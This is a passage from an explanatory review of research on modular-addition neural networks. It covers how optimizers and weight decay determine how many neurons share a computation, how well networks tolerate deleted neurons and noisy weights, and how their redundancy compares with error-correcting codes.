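| the gradient and the decay, by the same factor | 0.574 | 92 | 0.996 |

In the third row the gradients are as unequal as training makes them, yet the computation spreads out. In the last row the gradients are equal but the ratios are unchanged, and the computation stays concentrated. This is strong evidence that the spread depends on the ratio and not on the size of the gradient.

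Two other terms can have the same effect as coupled decay. One is the decay of a gain, a trainable number that multiplies a neuron's input before ReLU. Rescaling the decay of the gain and the outgoing weights, without changing any gradient, raised the participation ratio from 0.37 to almost 1. The other is Adam's ε, a small constant that prevents division by zero. In one transformer, the gradients became so small that ε dominated the denominator, and Adam no longer enlarged the smallest ones. Rescaling ε for each neuron raised the participation ratio from 0.61 to 0.98. But equalizing the gradients while keeping their ratio to ε fixed still raised it to 0.82, so ε explains only about half of the effect in that transformer.

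The disadvantage also has to stay with the same neurons. In another control, Sager and colleagues kept the gradients' unequal sizes but randomly reassigned them among neurons at every step, and the participation ratio rose to 0.99.

### Sharing one factor among several neurons

Equalizing credit loses most of its effect when neurons share a factor, because a shared factor preserves the relative differences within a set. Sager and colleagues divided the layer's neurons into arbitrary sets, unrelated to frequency, and multiplied all the gradients in each set by one number so that every set had the same average credit. The participation ratio was 0.99 when each neuron had its own factor, 0.75 with pairs, 0.70 with sets of four and close to 0.60 with sets of eight or more.

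A simplified model shows how such differences can last. Each unit has an incoming and an outgoing weight of equal size, so its contribution is the square of that size, and training continues until the contributions add up to 1. Suppose two units start with weights of 0.01 and 0.02. Ordinary training multiplies both weights by the same factor, so the contributions end at 0.2 and 0.8. Equalized training adds the same amount to both weights, so the contributions end at 0.49 and 0.51. After Sager and colleagues adjusted the model to match the result for the whole layer, it predicted ratios of 0.74, 0.83 and 1 for sets of four, two and one, fairly close to the measured values. However, the model includes neither Adam nor weight decay, so it describes another way for inequality to persist and can't explain why the ratio of gradient to decay matters so much in the real networks.

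Seven alternatives to Adam, including RMSProp, Lion, Muon and Shampoo, gave concentrated circuits, with participation ratios from 0.47 to 0.61, while an eighth, Nero, gave 0.986. Sager and colleagues attribute this to Nero being the only one of the eight that scales each neuron's gradient separately. But they also ran Nero without weight decay and the other seven with coupled decay, so the comparison can't separate the two possible causes. Adam-mini also scales each neuron separately, but gave only 0.586 with coupled decay. It scales the gradient and the decay together, so their ratio doesn't change.

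Deep feedback control is a better example of a spread that arises without equalization. This training method continually corrects the network's output and uses the corrections as each layer's learning signal, which is nearly equal across neurons. With the same Adam optimizer and decay as the ordinary networks, it produced about 235 effective neurons.

### The margin doesn't require the spread

Equalization hardly changed the margin. Averaged over the training questions, it was 5.02 after ordinary training and 5.15 after equalization, and the overall size of the weights rose only from 26.1 to 26.7. (The slightly larger average did not prevent the extra errors on unseen questions, where some margins must have become negative.)

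The number of neurons can vary so freely because splitting one neuron into several need not change the loss or a penalty on squared weights. In a ReLU network, for example, four copies of a neuron with all its incoming and outgoing weights halved can replace the original. Each copy contributes a quarter as much to the next layer, so the total output is the same. The sum of the squared weights is also the same, because there are four times as many weights and each square is a quarter as large.

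Morwani and colleagues prove a related result for squaring neurons in their maximum-margin theory. Under their limit on the sum of cubes, a network can divide its total strength among the best neurons in any proportion without changing the right answer's lead over the average of its rivals. The lead over the strongest rival still depends on how much strength each frequency receives. A network can therefore widen its margin for a given amount of weight by adding frequencies, but not by adding copies of the same neuron.

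When the margin does not determine how many neurons share a computation, the starting weights and the training method can. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (Wang, 2026) gives an extreme example in which several neurons with identical initial contributions learn to imitate one target neuron. If they all start with the same balance between incoming and outgoing weights, they share the task equally. If one starts with a much larger outgoing weight relative to its incoming weights, and the others start with the opposite imbalance, that neuron learns the whole task and the others' contributions vanish. Both networks end up computing the same function. The proof covers a small idealized problem, but it does not involve weight decay, so decay is not the only possible cause of unused neurons.

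### What the spread buys and costs

Sager and colleagues compared how well ordinary and fully equalized networks tolerated deleted neurons, withstood pruning, and adapted to a new operation. To measure tolerance, they deleted neurons at random, from largest to smallest outgoing weights, or greedily, choosing the most damaging deletion at each step. A tolerance of 1 would mean that accuracy stayed perfect throughout. Pruning instead removes the least important neurons first, to make the network smaller. To measure adaptation, they trained the whole network further on the new operation and counted the epochs until it reached 90% accuracy on unseen questions.

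| Test | Ordinary training | Full equalization | New network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance to random deletion | 0.674 | 0.770 | – |
| Tolerance to deletion, largest first | 0.332 | 0.581 | – |
| Greedy deletion: neurons removed before accuracy fell below 50% | 23 | 61 | – |
| Pruning, smallest first: share removed with accuracy at least 90% | 62% | 20% | – |
| Greedy pruning: neurons removed with accuracy at least 90% | 191 | 160 | – |
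| Epochs to learn subtraction | 640 | 1,540 | 1,410 |
| Epochs to learn multiplication | 1,800 | 1,940 | 1,200 |

The advantage under deletion is largest when the most important neurons are deleted first. It seems to come from the spread itself rather than from equalization. When Sager and colleagues forced the outgoing weights to a participation ratio of 0.99 without changing the gradients, tolerance to random deletion was 0.777, the same as for the equalized networks in that experiment. Dropout, which silences random neurons during training, also spread the computation and gave tolerances of 0.79 to 0.82, but it increased the margin as well.

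They explain the advantage with a formula for a score that is a sum of positive contributions. If each contribution has a probability ρ of disappearing, the score's standard deviation, as a share of its average, is

√(ρ / (1 − ρ)) / √(effective number of contributions)

With half the neurons deleted, the formula gives 8.1% for 154 effective neurons and 6.3% for 254. It shows the direction of the effect, but in modular addition some contributions are negative. On the clock face, a neuron with both shifts at 12 has a positive output for the inputs 2 and 2, but its output weight for the right answer, 4, is cos 120° = −0.5, so deleting it would raise the right answer's score. All these experiments delete whole neurons, so they don't show how a network would respond to small random errors in every weight.

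The concentrated networks were easier to prune because many of their neurons did almost nothing. The size of a pruned circuit depends heavily on training, so it is a poor guide to how many neurons the task needs. In layers of 2,048 neurons, greedy pruning to 95% accuracy left an average of 73 neurons after ordinary training and 171 after equalization. Adding a decayed gain to each neuron reduced the average to 18. In the equalized networks, removing the smallest neurons first left about 1,700, far more than greedy pruning did, so neurons with nearly equal weights can still differ in how much the computation depends on them.

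Engineers who build networks for small devices face the same trade-off between compactness and robustness. *Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection* (2025) notes that pruning makes a memory error more damaging, because the error is less likely to fall on a redundant weight. But a pruned network uses less memory, so fewer errors occur in it.

### Unused neurons and new tasks

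Unused neurons also help a network learn a related task. When Sager and colleagues removed them from the ordinary networks before training on subtraction, accuracy on addition hardly changed, but learning subtraction took 1,204 epochs instead of 652. The equalized networks took 1,480, so the unused neurons account for about two thirds of the difference between ordinary and equalized networks. Subtraction can use the same frequencies as addition but has to combine them differently, and unused neurons can learn the new combinations without disturbing the old ones.

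The advantage is limited to tasks of this kind. Adding 7 to every answer only requires changing the output, and both kinds of network learned it in just over 200 epochs. Multiplication does not use the same frequencies as addition, and a new network learned it faster than either trained one.

In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found that stronger weight decay during initial training can make a language model better at learning new tasks later. They tested models of up to 4 billion parameters. Unused neurons are an unlikely explanation, because the models were trained with AdamW, whose decoupled decay leaves far fewer of them. They propose other causes, such as less overfitting and internal representations that are easier to separate.

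### How far the result extends

Equalization has a much weaker effect under AdamW. In the modulo-31 networks it raised the participation ratio only from 0.91 to 0.96, and Sager and colleagues say their proposed cause doesn't explain this remaining difference. In a transformer for addition modulo 113 that used the settings of Nanda and colleagues, the ratio was already 0.955, and equalization didn't change it. A network for recognizing handwritten digits had a ratio of 0.99 after ordinary training. So concentrated circuits are not typical of trained networks in general.

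Weight decay can even accompany more redundancy. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) found that subsets of a layer's neurons in wide image networks could each capture all the relevant features of the data, but only if the networks were trained with weight decay.

Sager and colleagues also trained a language model with 30 million parameters on simple short stories.

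| Training method | Nearly unused neurons | Loss on unseen text | Tolerance to random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam with coupled decay | 24% | 1.378 | 0.422 |
| the same, with decay balanced for each neuron | 1.3% | 1.367 | 0.489 |
| AdamW | 0.9% | 1.330 | 0.487 |

Balancing the decay kept nearly all the neurons in use and slightly improved the predictions, so the spread did not reduce accuracy here. But AdamW did even better without any correction. The experiment supports the proposed cause in a language model and suggests that the problem is small with AdamW. According to *Adam symmetry theorem* (2025), developers of leading language models who disclose their optimizer all use variants of Adam, AdamW or Muon.

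Muon can also leave neurons unused. It adjusts a whole matrix of weights at once, and neurons with persistently small gradients can continue to receive small updates. *Aurora* (Dewulf, Pai and colleagues, 2026) examined two published language models trained with Muon. In Rnj-1, which has 8.3 billion parameters, about 5,600 of 524,288 neurons were effectively dead, most of them in the early layers. In Laguna-XS.2, about 28% of the 8,192 neurons in the first layer were effectively dead. The researchers call this check preliminary because they could observe the finished models but not their training. In their own training runs, giving every neuron in a layer an update of the same size prevented neurons from dying in this way.

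## What happens when the learned weights are multiplied by random factors?

When McCracken and colleagues multiplied the weights of one group in a trained network by random factors, mostly between 0.80 and 1.25, the loss stayed stable. This result comes from a single network, but the way groups produce their waves partly explains it. It also suggests that noise in all the groups at once would do more harm.

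### One group at a time

The network had learned addition modulo 91 and had no attention. McCracken and colleagues took one group of neurons at a time and multiplied each weight attached to those neurons by a separate factor *e*^*s*, drawing *s* from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. They tested every group at various values of σ and report that the loss remained stable even at σ = 0.225.

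At that setting, about two thirds of the factors lie between 0.80 and 1.25, and 95% lie between 0.64 and 1.55. The standard deviation of a single factor is 23% of its average.

A stable loss doesn't show that the right answer's margin over its rivals stayed the same. With only one rival, a margin of 20 gives a loss of about 2 × 10⁻⁹. If the margin shrinks to 15, the loss rises to about 3 × 10⁻⁷, which is about 150 times larger but still practically zero.

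McCracken and colleagues list four groups for this network, with frequencies 35, 25, 8 and 42. The group at 42 consists of fine-tuning neurons, which mix several multiples of 7. In their notes on the noise test, they mention two groups of four fine-tuning neurons each, so the list may leave out a fifth group.

### Deleting neurons from a group

In a companion test on the same network, McCracken and colleagues deleted increasing numbers of randomly chosen neurons from one group. Deleting all four neurons of a fine-tuning group barely affected accuracy. Because these groups contribute so little, the loss would probably stay stable under noise in them whether or not their neurons were redundant. Only the results for the groups of simple neurons can therefore show much about how well a group withstands noise.

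We can calculate the effect of deleting a whole group in an idealized version of this network, where every group produces a perfect wave of height 1 and the fine-tuning group has only its strongest frequency, 42.

| Deleted frequency | Margin |
|---|---|
| none | 1.02 |
| 42 | 0.59 |
| 25 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 0.38 |
| 35 | 0.15 |

The right answer still scores highest when any one group is missing, but it would tie with six others if the groups for frequencies 25 and 8 were both missing. Frequencies 35 and 42 can't break that tie because both are multiples of 7, as is 91, so each gives the same score to answers 13 places apart. Deleting one group at a time can't reveal this weakness.

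Nanda and colleagues ran a similar test on their transformer for addition modulo 113. Removing any one of its five key frequencies raised the loss significantly, while removing other frequencies did no harm. All five were therefore useful, but the network may not have needed all of them to answer correctly. Its original average loss was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, so even a thousandfold increase would have left it very low.

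Deleting part of a group can do more harm than deleting all of it. In the earlier clock-face example, the group has three squaring neurons at phases 0°, 120° and 240°. For 4 + 5, the complete group gives its highest score to 9. Without the neuron at 0°, it gives 8 a score of 3.36 and 9 a score of 2.80. The incomplete group therefore favours a wrong answer, which would not happen if the whole group were deleted.

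### Multiplying a whole group by one factor

The simplest case to analyse is one in which all the output weights of a group change by the same factor. The group's wave then keeps its shape and its peak, and only its height changes. Let *A* be the height of the wave with frequency *f*, and *g* the factor for that group. The right answer's lead over a rival *d* places away is

sum of *g* · *A* · (1 − cos(2π*fd*/*n*)) over all groups

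A cosine is never greater than 1, so no term can be negative if *g* is positive. A term is zero only if *fd* is a multiple of *n*. With a prime modulus this can't happen for a wrong answer, because *f* and *d* are both smaller than *n* and not zero. The lead is therefore positive, and the right answer still scores highest however unequal the factors are.

For a composite modulus, the argument also requires that no number greater than 1 divides the modulus and all the frequencies. The modulo-91 network meets this condition because frequencies 25 and 8 share no factor with 91. The argument still holds for networks in which both inputs use the same weights. Some groups in such a network barely respond to some inputs, but with an odd modulus the height of a group's wave is always positive.

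The random factors can change only the size of the margin. If the smallest factor is 0.8 and the largest is 1.25, the new margin lies between 0.8 and 1.25 times the old one. The next table shows examples for a modulus of 13, starting with waves of height 1.

| Factor for frequency 1 | Factor for frequency 3 | Factor for frequency 5 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.29 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.08 |
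| 1.25 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 2.67 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.17 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −0.75 |

Shrinking one wave to a tenth of its height halves the margin, but every answer remains correct. Reversing the wave's sign produces errors, because the group then gives the right answer its lowest score.

The factors in McCracken and colleagues' test can't reverse a weight's sign, because *e*^*s* is positive for every *s*. At σ = 0.225 this restriction makes little difference, since even if the factors were 1 plus a normal error with a standard deviation of 0.225, only four or five in a million would be negative. With a standard deviation of 1, about 16% of such factors would be negative.

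### Unequal changes within a group

The actual test multiplied each weight by its own random factor. The factors average slightly above 1, and a signal is multiplied once on the way into a neuron and once on the way out, so the wave becomes about 5% taller on average. This part of the effect is common to the whole group and harmless. The rest differs from neuron to neuron and disrupts the phase cancellation the group depends on.

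The three squaring neurons on the clock face show the difference. For 4 + 5, they give these scores after different changes to their output weights:

| Factors for the neurons at 0°, 120° and 240° | Score of 8 | Score of 9 | Score of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.42 | 2.80 | 2.42 |
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 1.94 | 2.24 | 1.94 |
| 1.25, 1, 0.8 | 1.49 | 2.20 | 2.31 |

Reducing all three neurons equally leaves 9 ranked first. The unequal factors are no more extreme, but they move the peak of the wave by two thirds of an hour, which puts 10 ahead of 9. With the same factors, the group also ranks 11 first when the sum is 10. For the other ten sums, the peak stays closest to the right answer.

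Here the same factor multiplies all of a neuron's output weights, so the group's output is still a cosine wave. McCracken and colleagues gave each output weight its own factor, which also makes the wave jagged because the scores of neighbouring answers change independently.

### How far do the errors average out?

Random factors should affect a larger group of neurons less, because independent errors partly cancel. *Guidance and Control Neural Network Acceleration using Memristors* (2025) gives the rule for analog chips, where engineers can spread one weight over several memristors, devices that store a number as a conductance. If the devices' errors are independent and of the same typical size, the weight's error shrinks with the square root of the number of devices.

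For a simple estimate, suppose that each neuron has one random factor on its input and one on its output. At σ = 0.225, the product of the two has a standard deviation of 33% of its average. McCracken and colleagues show one group with 14 neurons. If all 14 contributed equally, the error of their total would be 33%/√14, or about 9%.

This is too optimistic for ReLU neurons, because their contributions are far from equal and some are negative. If the neurons have evenly spread, independent phases and their weights follow cosine waves of height 1, a neuron's contribution to the right answer has a root mean square of 0.5 but an average of only 0.135, because positive and negative contributions largely cancel. The random errors don't cancel in the same way, because they depend on the size of each contribution, not on its sign.

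With a separate factor on each of a neuron's two input weights and on its output weight, the standard deviation of the error is about 0.16 per neuron. As a share of the total for *N* neurons, it is

0.16 · √*N* / (0.135 · *N*) ≈ 1.19/√*N*

For 14 neurons this gives 32%, more than three times the simple estimate. Reducing it to 9% would take almost 190 neurons. Even this calculation is only a rough guide to the trained network, because it leaves out the embedding, which makes each neuron's response to a number the sum of many products of weights.

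The other groups provide further protection as long as their weights are intact. Suppose the network has four equal groups of 14 such neurons, with frequencies 35, 25, 8 and 42. The highest-scoring wrong answers, 11 places away on either side, score 1.02 wave heights below the right answer. Noise in one group typically changes this gap by 0.32 to 0.44 wave heights, depending on the group. Each of these wrong answers would then score above the right answer on at most about 1% of questions.

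If all four groups are noisy, the typical change is about 0.71 wave heights, and each of the two nearest rivals would win about 8% of the time. The stable loss that McCracken and colleagues observed therefore does not rule out that the network would make many errors if noise affected all its groups at once.

### Why additive noise is different

Spreading a computation over more neurons protects against multiplicative noise because each neuron's weights, and therefore their errors, become smaller. Basalyga and Salinas (2005), in *When Response Variability Increases Neural Network Robustness to Synaptic Noise*, worked this out for a network of two input neurons driving one output neuron. When each weight changes by a random proportion, the added squared error grows with the sum of the squared weights, so many small weights add less error than a few large ones with the same total.

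Suppose a single layer of weights includes a weight of 1 with a random error of 23%. Replacing it with four weights of 0.25, each with an independent 23% error, halves the error of the total to 11.5%. Additive noise would instead give each of the four weights an independent error of 0.23, regardless of its size, so the replacement would double the error of the total from 23% to 46%.

A ReLU neuron has both incoming and outgoing weights, which changes the result for additive noise. As the previous section explained, four copies with all their weights halved can replace one neuron. The copies halve the error from multiplicative noise. Additive noise, however, is twice as large relative to each halved weight, and averaging over the four copies only cancels that increase, so the extra neurons give no protection, at least when the errors are small.

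Basalyga and Salinas calculated the best weights for simulated networks with noisy input neurons. The input noise favoured many small weights over a few large ones. This made the networks more accurate when multiplicative noise later changed the weights, but not when additive noise did.

Doubling every weight in a ReLU network without biases also doubles the errors that multiplicative noise causes in the weights. All the noisy logits grow by the same factor, so the network gives exactly the same answers as before. Larger weights can therefore reduce the loss under multiplicative noise, but they can't make more answers correct. They do help against additive noise of a fixed size.

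*Internal noise in deep neural networks* compares additive and multiplicative noise on the outputs of neurons instead of the weights. Multiplying a neuron's output by a random factor has the same effect as multiplying all its outgoing weights by that factor, but this study drew new factors for every image. Without noise, a network with one hidden layer of 20 neurons recognized handwritten digits with about 94% accuracy. At the highest noise intensity, accuracy fell to 47.8% with multiplicative noise and 31.6% with additive noise.

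Part of this difference arises because the neurons had outputs between 0 and 1, so multiplying the noise by the output always made it smaller. Most of these networks also had very few neurons per layer, so the comparison provides little evidence about redundancy. In deeper networks, noise in an earlier layer did more harm than noise in a later one.

### Noise on the smallest weights

*Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks* studies image classifiers that each distinguish two types of image. For handwritten digits, the easy task was telling 0 from 7 and the hard one was telling 7 from 9. The researchers trained 100 networks for each task from different random starts. When they added random amounts to all the weights, the networks for the easy task kept substantially more of their accuracy.

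The multiplicative test changed only the smallest 30%, 70% or 90% of the weights. Accuracy fell as the noise grew when 30% or 70% were changed, and it fell rapidly for every type of network when 90% were changed.

The factors in this test lie between −*a* and *a*, so they average 0 instead of 1. When *a* is 0.1, every affected weight loses at least 90% of its size, which almost deletes it. Raising *a* replaces the deleted weights with larger and larger random ones. The test therefore combines pruning with random signs, while the factors *e*^*s* leave a weight close to its learned value when σ is small.

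In another test in the same study, the researchers shuffled the sizes of the positive weights among themselves and did the same for the negative weights, so every connection kept its sign. Accuracy hardly changed on the easy task but dropped sharply on the hard one, so preserving the signs is not enough when a task requires fine distinctions.

### Noise on every weight

In *CorrectNet*, Eldebiky, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used the same type of factor as McCracken and colleagues but applied it to all the weights of image classifiers, to imitate manufacturing errors in analog chips. For each network, they drew 250 sets of factors with σ = 0.5, which puts about two thirds of the factors between 0.61 and 1.65.

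| Network and images | Accuracy without noise | Average accuracy with noise | Accuracy of guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, 100 types of object | 70.52% | 1.69% | 1% |
| VGG16, 10 types of object | 93.2% | 16.01% | 10% |
| LeNet-5, 10 types of object | 80.89% | 25.29% | 10% |
| LeNet-5, handwritten digits | 98.79% | 84.58% | 10% |

None of these factors changes the sign of a weight, yet three of the four networks lose most of their accuracy. VGG16 has many more layers than LeNet-5 and loses more accuracy on the same images. Eldebiky and colleagues attribute this to errors accumulating across layers, with later layers amplifying errors from earlier ones.

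They tested this explanation by training networks in which no layer could amplify a change in its input, even when the random factors were unusually large. This protected the networks when only the later layers were noisy, but noise in the early layers still reduced accuracy considerably. To recover the remaining lost accuracy, they added small correcting layers, which they assumed would run on noise-free digital circuits. With both measures, VGG16 reached 67.01% accuracy on the 100 types of object, using 1% more weights.

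These results are consistent with the stable loss in the modular addition network, because the noise here was more than twice as strong and affected every layer. By the estimate above, σ = 0.5 in all four groups would typically change the right answer's lead by about 1.7 wave heights, which is more than the lead itself. The stable loss with σ = 0.225 in one group is therefore no reason to expect a network to tolerate stronger noise everywhere.

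### Missing controls

A single network can't show how much of the result is typical, because different random starts produce different frequencies and group sizes, and both affect the outcome. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues later returned to modular addition in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (2025), but to test whether different types of transformer learn the same algorithm. Repeating the noise test would require many networks and many sets of random factors for each, as in the experiments of Eldebiky and colleagues.

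A test of how well the network withstands multiplicative noise would need to apply noise to all the groups of weights at once. Adding noise to one group tests how well the others compensate for it, which depends on the number of groups and their frequencies. Adding it to every group also tests whether the errors average out within each group.

The third missing control is a comparison of networks with different numbers of groups but the same overall weight size. Without it, a network with more groups might keep a lower loss only because it started with a larger margin. Measuring accuracy as well as loss would partly solve this problem, since scaling up all the weights doesn't change a network's answers under multiplicative noise. The networks should also have the same total number of neurons, because otherwise those with more groups would also have more neurons over which to average the errors.

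Sager and colleagues trained pairs of networks that could be used to test how redundancy within groups affects robustness to multiplicative noise. The networks in each pair have similar margins and weight sizes but spread the computation differently over neurons. Sager and colleagues tested robustness only by deleting neurons, and they limit their claim about robustness to deletion. If errors are inversely proportional to the square root of the effective number of neurons, multiplicative noise should cause errors about 22% smaller in the equalized networks with 256 neurons per layer than in their counterparts. With 2,048 neurons per layer, where the effective number rises from 332 to 2,046, the errors should be about 60% smaller.

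*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) reports that networks built from larger modules kept more of their accuracy when the researchers disturbed their weights, and attributes this to greater redundancy. But among networks with modules of fewer than 60 neurons, those trained indirectly, with a second network generating their weights, were significantly more robust than those trained directly. Size alone is therefore not a reliable guide to how well a network tolerates noise, because the way it acquires its weights can also matter even when the number of neurons stays the same.

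## Is this redundancy error correction, and does noise in training produce it?

A modular addition network can lose a whole frequency group and still give the right answer, much as an error-correcting code can recover a message after part of it is lost. But nothing in the network detects or repairs a faulty group, and this redundancy arises without any noise in training. Training with noise makes networks more tolerant of damage, though often by means other than redundancy.

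### Storing a number as remainders

An error-correcting code writes a message with more symbols than it needs, so that a receiver can recover the message when some symbols are missing or wrong. The code most like modular addition stores remainders. For example, each number from 0 to 76 can be stored as its remainders after division by 7, 11 and 13. These divisors have no common factors, and the product of any two is at least 77, so any two remainders determine the number and the third is redundant. The number 10 is stored as 3, 10, 10. If the middle remainder is lost, 10 is still the only number in the range that fits the other two.

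A wrong remainder is harder to correct than a missing one. Suppose the remainders 3, 10, 10 become 3, 4, 10. No number from 0 to 76 has these three remainders, so we know there is an error. But 10 fits the first and last remainders and 59 fits the first two, so we can't tell which number is right. Storing a fourth remainder, after division by 17, would show that it is 10. The stored remainder would be 10, while 59 leaves a remainder of 8, so 10 would fit three of the four stored remainders and 59 only two.

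A message's codeword is the sequence of symbols that represents it, and the Hamming distance between two codewords is the number of positions in which they differ. With four remainders, the Hamming distance between any two codewords is at least three, which is enough to recover two missing symbols or correct one wrong symbol.

### Missing groups and false groups

The network with a modulus of 13 and frequencies 1, 3 and 5 has a margin of 2.29 when every wave has height 1. The next table shows what happens when one group is missing, and what can happen when one group's wave keeps its height but peaks at a wrong answer.

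| Affected frequency | Margin if the group is missing | Distance of the false peak from the right answer | Score of the right answer | Score at the false peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 5 places | 1.25 | 2.45 |
| 3 | 1.31 | 2 places | 1.03 | 1.69 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 1 place | 1.25 | 2.01 |

With three groups, the right answer still wins when any one is missing, but a single false group can make a wrong answer win. Like the three remainders in the example above, the groups can make up for a loss but can't correct an error. With all six frequencies, the right answer also wins despite any one false wave of normal height, leading by at least 2.5 wherever that wave peaks.

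We can make the comparison with codes exact. Each answer *k* has a codeword made up of cos(2π*fk*/*n*) and sin(2π*fk*/*n*) for every frequency *f*, so three frequencies give six numbers. Together, the groups compute six such numbers for *a* + *b*. The logit of *k* is the inner product of the two lists, or the sum of the products of their matching entries. Because all the codeword vectors have the same Euclidean length, the answer with the largest logit is the one whose codeword is nearest to what the groups computed.

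The squared distance between two codewords is twice the lead that one answer has over the other. A margin of 2.29 therefore puts the nearest codewords 2.14 apart, and the answer stays right as long as damage moves the six numbers by less than half that distance, 1.07. If training widens the margins by adding suitable frequencies, it also moves the codewords apart relative to the waves' height, so a network can learn something like a code without encountering noise.

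### What a real code does in addition

Picking the nearest codeword gives the right answer but leaves the fault in place. The damaged group still contributes its wrong wave on every later input, and a second fault adds to the first. A decoder for remainders would instead compare the remainders, identify the wrong one and replace it.

In *Repair Brain Damage*, Lu, Cho and colleagues (2026) correct errors in a network's weights by first adjusting the weights of a trained layer to satisfy a set of linear equations. One of these makes the last row of a weight matrix equal to minus the sum of the other rows, so the layer's outputs, before the activation function, must add up to zero. If they don't, a weight or a calculation is wrong. An optimization procedure then searches for the smallest set of weight changes that satisfies all the equations again. In a network for handwritten digits, the method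 handled up to 210 wrong weights among the 200,704 in the first layer. It adds no weights, but it needs the equations, a separate check and a repair procedure, and a modular addition network has none of these.

The comparison also depends on the modulus. The designer of a remainder code chooses divisors that leave enough information after any expected loss, but training does not guarantee this. With a composite modulus, the surviving groups can leave several answers tied, as in the modulo-91 example in the previous section. When McCracken and colleagues plotted the two strongest components of that network's learned embedding, both of frequency 35, the 91 numbers fell onto only 13 points, with seven numbers at each. This group therefore supplies only the remainder after division by 13 and cannot distinguish between answers that share it.

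### Choosing the codewords in advance

Engineers can also give a classifier codewords of their own choice. Most classifiers have one output per class, and the target for each class is a 1 at its own output and 0 everywhere else. With error-correcting output codes, each class has a longer codeword of positive and negative ones. The network produces one number per position and chooses the class whose codeword has the largest inner product with these numbers. Four classes could have these codewords:

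| Class | Codeword |
|---|---|
| A | + + + + + + |
| B | + + − − − − |
| C | − − + + − − |
| D | − − − − + + |

Any two of these codewords differ in four positions, so one output with the wrong sign doesn't change the chosen class. With the usual codewords, which differ in only two positions, one wrong output can produce a tie.

In *Error Correction Output Codes for Robust Neural Networks against Weight-errors*, Yu, Jing and colleagues (2024) argue that the usual codewords limit how accurate a network can be when its weights contain errors. In *HiER-BLS*, Zhang, Chen and Liu (2026) extend this theory to networks of limited width in which training fits only the output weights. They prove that a prediction stays the same if the errors move the outputs by less than the distance to the nearest boundary between two codewords. A robust network therefore needs widely separated codewords and outputs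 that change little when the weights change.

In their experiments on ten datasets, longer codes kept improving accuracy under strong additive noise in the weights after accuracy without noise had nearly leveled off. Averaging can explain this. If the code is twice as long and the codewords differ in twice as many positions, the correct class's lead doubles, but the combined effect of independent output errors grows by only a factor of √2. Extra frequency groups have a similar effect.

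### Do deeper networks learn a code?

In an appendix, McCracken and colleagues claim that "deep networks learn error correcting codes". Their evidence is that networks with more layers learned fewer frequencies under almost all the training settings tested, yet had lower loss and larger margins. If all waves had a fixed height, fewer frequencies should usually mean smaller margins.

They attribute this to later layers repeating the first layer's work. Some neurons in the second layer contain the same separate waves in *a* and *b* as the first layer, while others contain waves in *a* + *b*. The right answer gets support from both, and its score grows in proportion to the number of layers.

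From this they conjecture that, with one hidden layer and enough frequencies, each wrong answer has a probability of at most about *n*^(−*c*) for some constant *c*, and that with more layers the exponent is multiplied by the number of layers. If *c* were 1, a wrong answer modulo 59 would have a probability of up to about 1 in 59 with one layer and 1 in 12 million with four. The measured losses don't establish this rate, because many other rates would also make deeper networks better.

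The measurements also have a simpler explanation. According to the earlier estimate of weight penalties, adding layers lowers the penalty for tall waves and reduces the benefit of additional groups. The estimate therefore predicts fewer frequencies in deeper networks, and allows for larger margins, even if no layer corrects errors. Adding the same scores four times is equivalent to multiplying them by four, which lowers the loss without changing any answer.

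A later layer is also a poor backup for an earlier one in a network without attention, because each layer usually receives only the previous layer's output. If the first layer loses a frequency, the second has no other source for it. The second layer might average out small errors in the first, but in the image classifiers of Eldebiky and colleagues, later layers amplified such errors. Damaging the first layer in shallow and deep networks with equal margins would show which effect dominates in modular addition.

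### Noisy weights during training

In *Synaptic Weight Noise During MLP Learning Enhances Fault-Tolerance, Generalisation and Learning Trajectory* (1992), Murray and Edwards changed every weight by a random percentage during training. The largest change was 40% in either direction, and they lowered the noise to 1% as training neared its end. The 40% limit corresponds to a standard deviation of 23%, the same as in McCracken and colleagues' noise test on a finished network.

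They also worked out what such noise does to the quantity that training minimizes. For one weight *w* and one output *o*, the error is ½(*o* − *t*)², where *t* is the target. Noise changes the weight to *w*(1 + *s*), where *s* is random with mean 0 and variance σ². Expanding the output to second order in *s* and averaging over the noise adds this amount to the error:

½σ²*w*² · [(d*o*/d*w*)² + (*o* − *t*) · d²*o*/d*w*²]

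The first term in the brackets penalises relying heavily on any one weight. It favours many small weights over a few large ones, as in Basalyga and Salinas's calculation, so training spreads the computation even though redundancy isn't an explicit goal.

The second term can be positive or negative and shrinks as the output approaches its target, so it matters mainly early in training. Murray and Edwards argue that it helps training reach a good solution sooner. On one of their tasks, recognizing the 26 letters, each drawn on a 5 × 5 pixel grid, noise of up to about 30% shortened training, while stronger noise made it erratic.

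They trained 35 networks for each noise level and task, using small networks to limit natural redundancy, and then removed up to a quarter of the weights at random. The networks trained with more noise lost accuracy more slowly. On the other task, deciding whether a small image shows an eye, accuracy on new images also rose from 67.9% without noise to 75.4% with 40% noise.

These results support the prediction of a more even spread, but Murray and Edwards tested it by removing weights, and they point out that the expansion is accurate only for weak noise. An even spread also lacks the separated codewords that would let a network recover from a false signal.

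### Defences other than redundancy

Training with noise doesn't always make a network spread an answer over many groups of weights. In *Walking Noise*, Borras, Klein and Fröning (2022) trained image and speech classifiers while adding noise to the outputs of one layer at a time, or multiplying those outputs by random factors. Because they applied the noise to neurons' outputs, their results may not fully apply to noisy weights.

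Training with additive noise produced larger weights, the defence described earlier. This happened mostly in networks with batch normalization, a step that rescales each layer's outputs to a standard spread. In one such network, the weights grew to between 13 and 51 times the average size they had when the researchers limited them to values between −1 and 1. Without batch normalization, the limit made little difference.

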